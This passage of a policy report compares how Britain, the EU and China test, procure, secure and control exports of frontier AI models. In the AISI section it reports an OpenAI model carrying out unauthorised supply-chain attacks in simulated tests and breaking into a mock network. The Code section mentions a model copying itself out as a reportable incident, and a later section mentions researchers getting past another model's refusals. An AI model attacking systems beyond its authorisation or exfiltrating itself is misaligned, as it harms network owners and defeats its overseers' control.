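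As the landlord, the Energy Department can also ask for security measures. None of these data centres is finished, so they could still include the shielding and separate networks of SL5, and a frontier lab may one day keep its most valuable weights there. The department has more experience than most landlords in guarding secrets from foreign spies, and it could still write such requirements into the lease at Savannah River.

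## How Britain, the European Union and China approach the same problem

The US Energy Department can offer frontier labs land, computers and secret data because the leading labs are American. Britain and the European Union (EU) depend mainly on companies that answer to another government. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. France's Mistral builds good models but is not a frontier lab. China has several strong labs, but they have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals and release many of their best models for free.

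| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the models | Mostly American labs | Mostly American labs, plus Mistral | Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu |
| How the state sees inside them | Voluntary testing | Legal power to demand information and run tests | Compulsory assessment before public launch |
| How it buys for defence | National contracts that favour British suppliers | Each member state buys for itself | Tenders, many of them won by private firms |
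| How it guards what it has | Power to block foreign takeovers | Security duties for developers | Export licences |
| Main cost to competitiveness | Access that Washington can interrupt | Paperwork, and no hold over models sold elsewhere | Delay for firms that want to expand abroad |

### What Britain's testers can see

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it much larger than CAISI, its American counterpart. It is a research body and cannot compel a lab to do anything. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have voluntarily agreed to let AISI examine their models before release.

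Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more access to AI models than a customer would. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its release, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. The model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Another AI system simulated everything the model interacted with, so the model could not repeat July's attack on Hugging Face.

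OpenAI also let the AI Security Institute test its models without safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The tests used a mock company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had reviewed its security and planted no way in, but both Astra models broke into it.

The public doesn't always know which models AISI has had access to. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But AISI does publish many of its results, whereas CAISI has stopped doing so.

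### Five weeks without Mythos 5.1

At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only and did not submit it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. OpenAI let AISI test Astra the same week.

The reason became clearer later that month, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both labs to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that the rule applied "because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI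 models* (2026).

In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days from the first report of the request until access was restored. For Mythos 5.1, at least five weeks passed between its release and the reversal.

Washington had some reason to want the first look, because a model that finds flaws in American networks is sensitive until somebody repairs them. But AISI tests models to find dangers, and the labs can fix what it reports before release. Keeping AISI out meant that fewer experts were checking American models. Testing in sequence also takes longer. If the American review takes 30 days and the British one takes 14, a lab waits 44 days, but only 30 if the reviews run at the same time.

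Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access to models. It could help private testing companies become trusted suppliers and study how to verify what AI agents have done. AISI already has some influence that doesn't depend on early access, since several other national institutes use Inspect, its free testing software. The proposed work would give the institute more to do if Washington blocked its access again, but private testers would need access to the models too.

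### Whether Britain should make testing compulsory

In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British law. It notes that the state has no legal right to see a model before release, to be told about incidents or to halt a dangerous release. The committee wants laws to close all ten, including a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

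In August Narayan defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In October the government announced some legal changes and a new incident-response effort, Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But on December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing on the grounds that Britain could lose access to models developed abroad if it passed such a law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

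Companies alone would probably not carry out that threat. Suppose a lab earns £1 billion a year in Britain, and a compulsory test adds £10 million and two weeks to each release. The lab would be very unlikely to leave the market over that, but it might launch each model two weeks late in Britain, which would put its British customers at some disadvantage.

Reynolds's worry makes more sense if the American government objects. In September the White House asked labs to withhold models they had been willing to share. If British law had required them to share, they would have had to disobey one government or keep the models out of Britain, and they would probably have obeyed Washington. But Britain lost access in September without any such law, which weakens his argument.

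A law could still make labs less willing to give AISI access to their models, because they might come to see it as a regulator. RUSI, a British defence research institute, reports that labs are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office for this reason. Britain could reduce the risk by giving the legal powers to another body and leaving AISI to run the tests. It could also start with procurement, requiring tests only for models that public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure want to use.

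### A sovereign model from a very small company

Britain's other approach is to build a model that no foreign government can switch off. In June 2026 BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and eight other organisations, including BT, HSBC and Lloyds, agreed to help design one called Lumen Sovereign. Cosine, a company founded in 2022, will build it. RUSI quotes a description of the model as Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

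BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026) argues that with its own model, Britain would keep advanced AI even in the worst case. The article appeared on June 9, three days before the American order that cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

The model's backers have promised advice rather than money. They signed memorandums of understanding to shape its uses, security and governance, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. Cosine has raised $8 million from investors, less than 1% of the $1 billion a company would have to spend over three years to reach the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act.

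The state provides the computing power through a £500 million programme to support British AI companies. Cosine will train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. The company plans to build the model from scratch instead of adapting an open-weight one, and to let customers run it on their own isolated networks. It aims to have the model ready by the end of 2026.

Cosine probably doesn't have access to enough computing power to train a true frontier model. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, about twice as many as Venado, the machine at Los Alamos. At a fifth of its theoretical speed, the whole machine would need about nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the lowest threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Cosine has to share it with other researchers. A quarter of the machine for six months would provide about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about a sixth of the threshold.

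A smaller model could still be worth having. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes Lumen Sovereign as a coding model, and Cosine's earlier coding models did well against much larger rivals on independent tests. They also handle old programming languages such as COBOL and Ada, which banks and weapons systems still use but most AI tools handle badly. A bank that cannot legally send its data to America may prefer a modest model it can run itself.

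The project's purpose has since broadened. In September the Welsh Government agreed to supply data and expertise to improve the model's Welsh, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI* (2026). This is useful for public services, but it gives a small team with a close deadline another task.

An existing open-weight model would also keep working if Washington objected, and would probably be more capable than one built from scratch. But most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a defence company cannot easily prove that a foreign model has no hidden behaviour. Building from scratch avoids that doubt but does not end dependence on America, because Isambard-AI runs on American chips. Britain's wider £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh and support for British chip companies, according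 to *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026).

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that the government directed departments in March 2026 to prioritise British AI suppliers. The Ministry of Defence also has a tool that automatically scores competing models on military tasks. The two could conflict if the tool scores a British model well below an American one. Officials would then have to decide how much performance to give up for national control.

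A 2021 law also lets Britain stop foreigners from buying its AI companies. It protects firms like Cosine, but Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014.

### What Brussels can demand

The EU has the legal powers that Britain's MPs want. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through the normal interface or by other means, including the source code. It can use Article 92 if the documents are not enough to establish whether a developer is complying, or to investigate dangers that could affect the whole EU.

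The strictest duties apply to models that pose such "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model poses them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so even a modest Lumen Sovereign could qualify if Cosine sold it in the EU. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

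There is little enforcement by which to judge the Commission's powers. The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. For the first year it relied on cooperation, much as Britain does. The powers may still have influenced companies that expected to face them, though that effect is hard to separate from their wish to look responsible.

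These powers are public, unlike the threshold for the American review, but the rules are vague in places. RUSI points out that labs following the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate access", which the Code does not define. A lab could offer an ordinary customer account and call that appropriate, though an evaluator would learn far more from a version of the model without safeguards.

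### The Code's security terms

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act, but has to show in another way that it complies.

Signatories agree to protect their models against outside criminals, disloyal staff and other attackers they can expect. This is close to RAND's SL3. They should keep a list of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, check the backgrounds of people with access, and let outsiders test their defences. If somebody steals the weights, or a model copies itself out, the company should report the incident within five days of learning about it. The limit is two days for an incident that seriously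 disrupts critical infrastructure.

The Code's security commitment does not apply to any model that is less capable than one whose weights are free to download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. It also limits how long the protection lasts. If open-weight models trail by five months, a lab could stop applying the commitment to a model about five months after its release. The most valuable algorithmic insights may stay valuable for much longer, but the commitment mainly covers models and the computers that hold them.

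### Defence and access to Mythos

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that a European lab that refused a military use could rely only on its contract, with no regulator to turn to.

The contrast with America is smaller than it sounds, because no American AI regulator helped Anthropic either. Anthropic had to go to court, and a European company could also ask a judge to review how a government had treated it. The AI Act's military exclusion matters more to people who are not party to the contract, because EU regulators cannot check whether a targeting system is safe. The Act still covers a general-purpose model that a lab also sells to civilians, so the Commission could test the model underneath a military product.

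Defence purchasing remains with the member states. France, for example, announced a framework agreement in January 2026 that lets its armed forces use Mistral's models on French-controlled computers. A country without a comparable developer of its own has to choose between a foreign supplier and an open-weight model.

The Act does not entitle Europe to models that labs choose not to sell there. RUSI thinks Anthropic was partly trying to make amends with European organisations when it widened access to Mythos on June 2. Ten days later the American order cut off their access, and in September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only in the United States. The Commission's powers apply to models on the EU market, so they are weakest when a lab considers a model too dangerous to sell widely. European hospitals and banks run the same software as American ones, so attackers could target both, regardless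 of which have access to the models.

The Commission has responded with its Technological Sovereignty Package. According to RUSI, the package includes an open-source strategy with "EU-grown tools" and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to increase Europe's capacity to build infrastructure for frontier AI. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal, and data centres take years to build, so it will do little for a company that loses access to its American model next spring.

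Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That might deter a weak order, but the service could still stop while judges considered the case.

European rules also slow companies down. Some American companies have launched AI products later in Europe than at home, although privacy and competition law caused many of the early delays. The AI Act adds documentation and risk assessments, and may require testing. Large labs can afford to comply, and European start-ups whose models fall below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from the heaviest duties.

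### How the Chinese state sees inside its models

Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer a chatbot to the public. A technical standard from February 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" did not include the first of these targets. The Chinese standard uses a good method for censorship, since many of the forbidden questions concern politics. Passing it is also weak evidence about whether a model could attack a hospital's network.

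### How the Chinese military buys from private firms

The Chinese military publishes some of its tenders. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and found 273 suppliers. Most were private technology companies founded since 2010, and only 8% were on American sanctions or export-control lists. The study estimated that the military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI.

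CSET's later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covered 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won more than one. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 reported no state ownership. The large state arms companies and their institutes remain important, but the military also buys from a wide range of young private firms.

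Almost four-fifths of the winners had only one contract, so few could use the military's dependence on them to dictate terms. These contracts are only loosely comparable to the Pentagon's four big awards, because most were for particular systems and components, while the Pentagon's were for access to frontier models. The data also covers only what the military chose to publish, so it probably leaves out the most sensitive work.

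Open weights simplify military buying further. In October 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen military tenders mentioned DeepSeek. An army can download a model and run it on an isolated network without telling the developer, so it doesn't have to negotiate a usage policy, and no supplier can withdraw the service. Other armies can use the same model in the same way.

A Chinese lab that objected to military use of its AI would have little protection. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and courts answer to the Communist Party. The lack of a public dispute like Anthropic's is therefore not evidence that Chinese engineers have fewer doubts about military AI.

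### The draft controls on 23 technologies

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad. Foreigners could still use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

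The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which treated a foreigner's conversation with Fable 5 as an export. It draws the line at the transfer of the technology itself, where many American lawyers thought it already was. A Brazilian company could keep sending questions to a server in Shanghai, but the lab would need a licence to install a restricted model in São Paulo.

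The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. New open-source exports would get a simpler licence, and the ministry says that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* from ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology.

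China can publish a finished model's weights and still keep the methods that would help a rival build the next one, because weights do not reveal everything about how a lab trained the model or ran thousands of chips together. Publishing weights also wins users abroad. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national programme builds on it.

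The simplified licence would do little harm to open-source development if officials approved every new release quickly, but they could later use it to hold back a model they considered too dangerous or too useful to the military. Much depends on how the final rules treat unpublished weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared, so the proposal had not stopped open releases.

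Chinese companies could lose business because of the controls. A foreign bank that wants to run a restricted model on its own machines would have to wait for Beijing's approval, and might choose an American supplier instead. Foreign customers would also learn that China, like the United States, can interrupt a supply they depend on, although weights they have already downloaded would keep working.

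### Kimi K3.1 Pro with less hacking material

Moonshot tried to make the open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro safer by removing cyberattack material from its training data. According to The Next Web's October report on the launch, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above its predecessor's 33%.

The model therefore failed 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, but Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. AISI still found the new model comparable to Claude Mythos 5. A model that is very good at reading and writing code can apparently work out much of what it would have learned from the missing documents.

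Removing hacking material still has an advantage over training a model to refuse. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's refusals with simple techniques, but no wording can draw out knowledge that a model does not have. An attacker would have to train Kimi further on hacking material, which takes more skill and money, though anyone with the weights can do it. The removal also makes Kimi less useful to defenders looking for flaws.

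Other developers of open-weight models could copy the method and remove more. The sacrifice is small if a lab can halve a model's hacking skill while barely reducing its ordinary coding skill. But if both fall together, a company in a close race has a strong reason not to try.

### What each could borrow

The United States could learn from AISI that a testing body can publish a great deal without giving attackers instructions. It could also copy the EU's practice of writing down what officials may demand, and adopt the Chinese draft's clearer boundary around exports.

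Britain and the EU each have part of what a good testing system needs. AISI has skilled testers whom labs have trusted, while the Commission has the power to require testing. The two could cooperate without Britain adopting the AI Act, for instance if the Commission appointed British experts to carry out some of its evaluations. Labs might then share less with AISI voluntarily, so the arrangement would need clear limits on what the British testers could pass on to the Commission.

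China could benefit from independent testers with access to models before release, because nobody can recall a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro after its weights are public. Western defence ministries could also learn from the Chinese military's use of many small suppliers, at least for the specialised software around a frontier model.

Other parts of the comparison do not apply to the United States. Britain and the EU can favour strict testing with little harm to their own industry, because it mainly delays American labs. They have never had to decide whether to hold back a national champion in a close race with China, or whether to share its best model with allies. If Mistral or Cosine reached the frontier, British and EU policy might become much more like American policy.

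China is the hardest case to compare because its courts reveal less about how officials make decisions. Judge Lin's proceedings brought out internal documents, and the government had to withdraw some of its claims. A Chinese company that lost its military customers or an export licence would have no similar way to make officials explain themselves. Outsiders can read the draft rules and count the published tenders, but they are unlikely to learn how often an official decides the matter by telephone.
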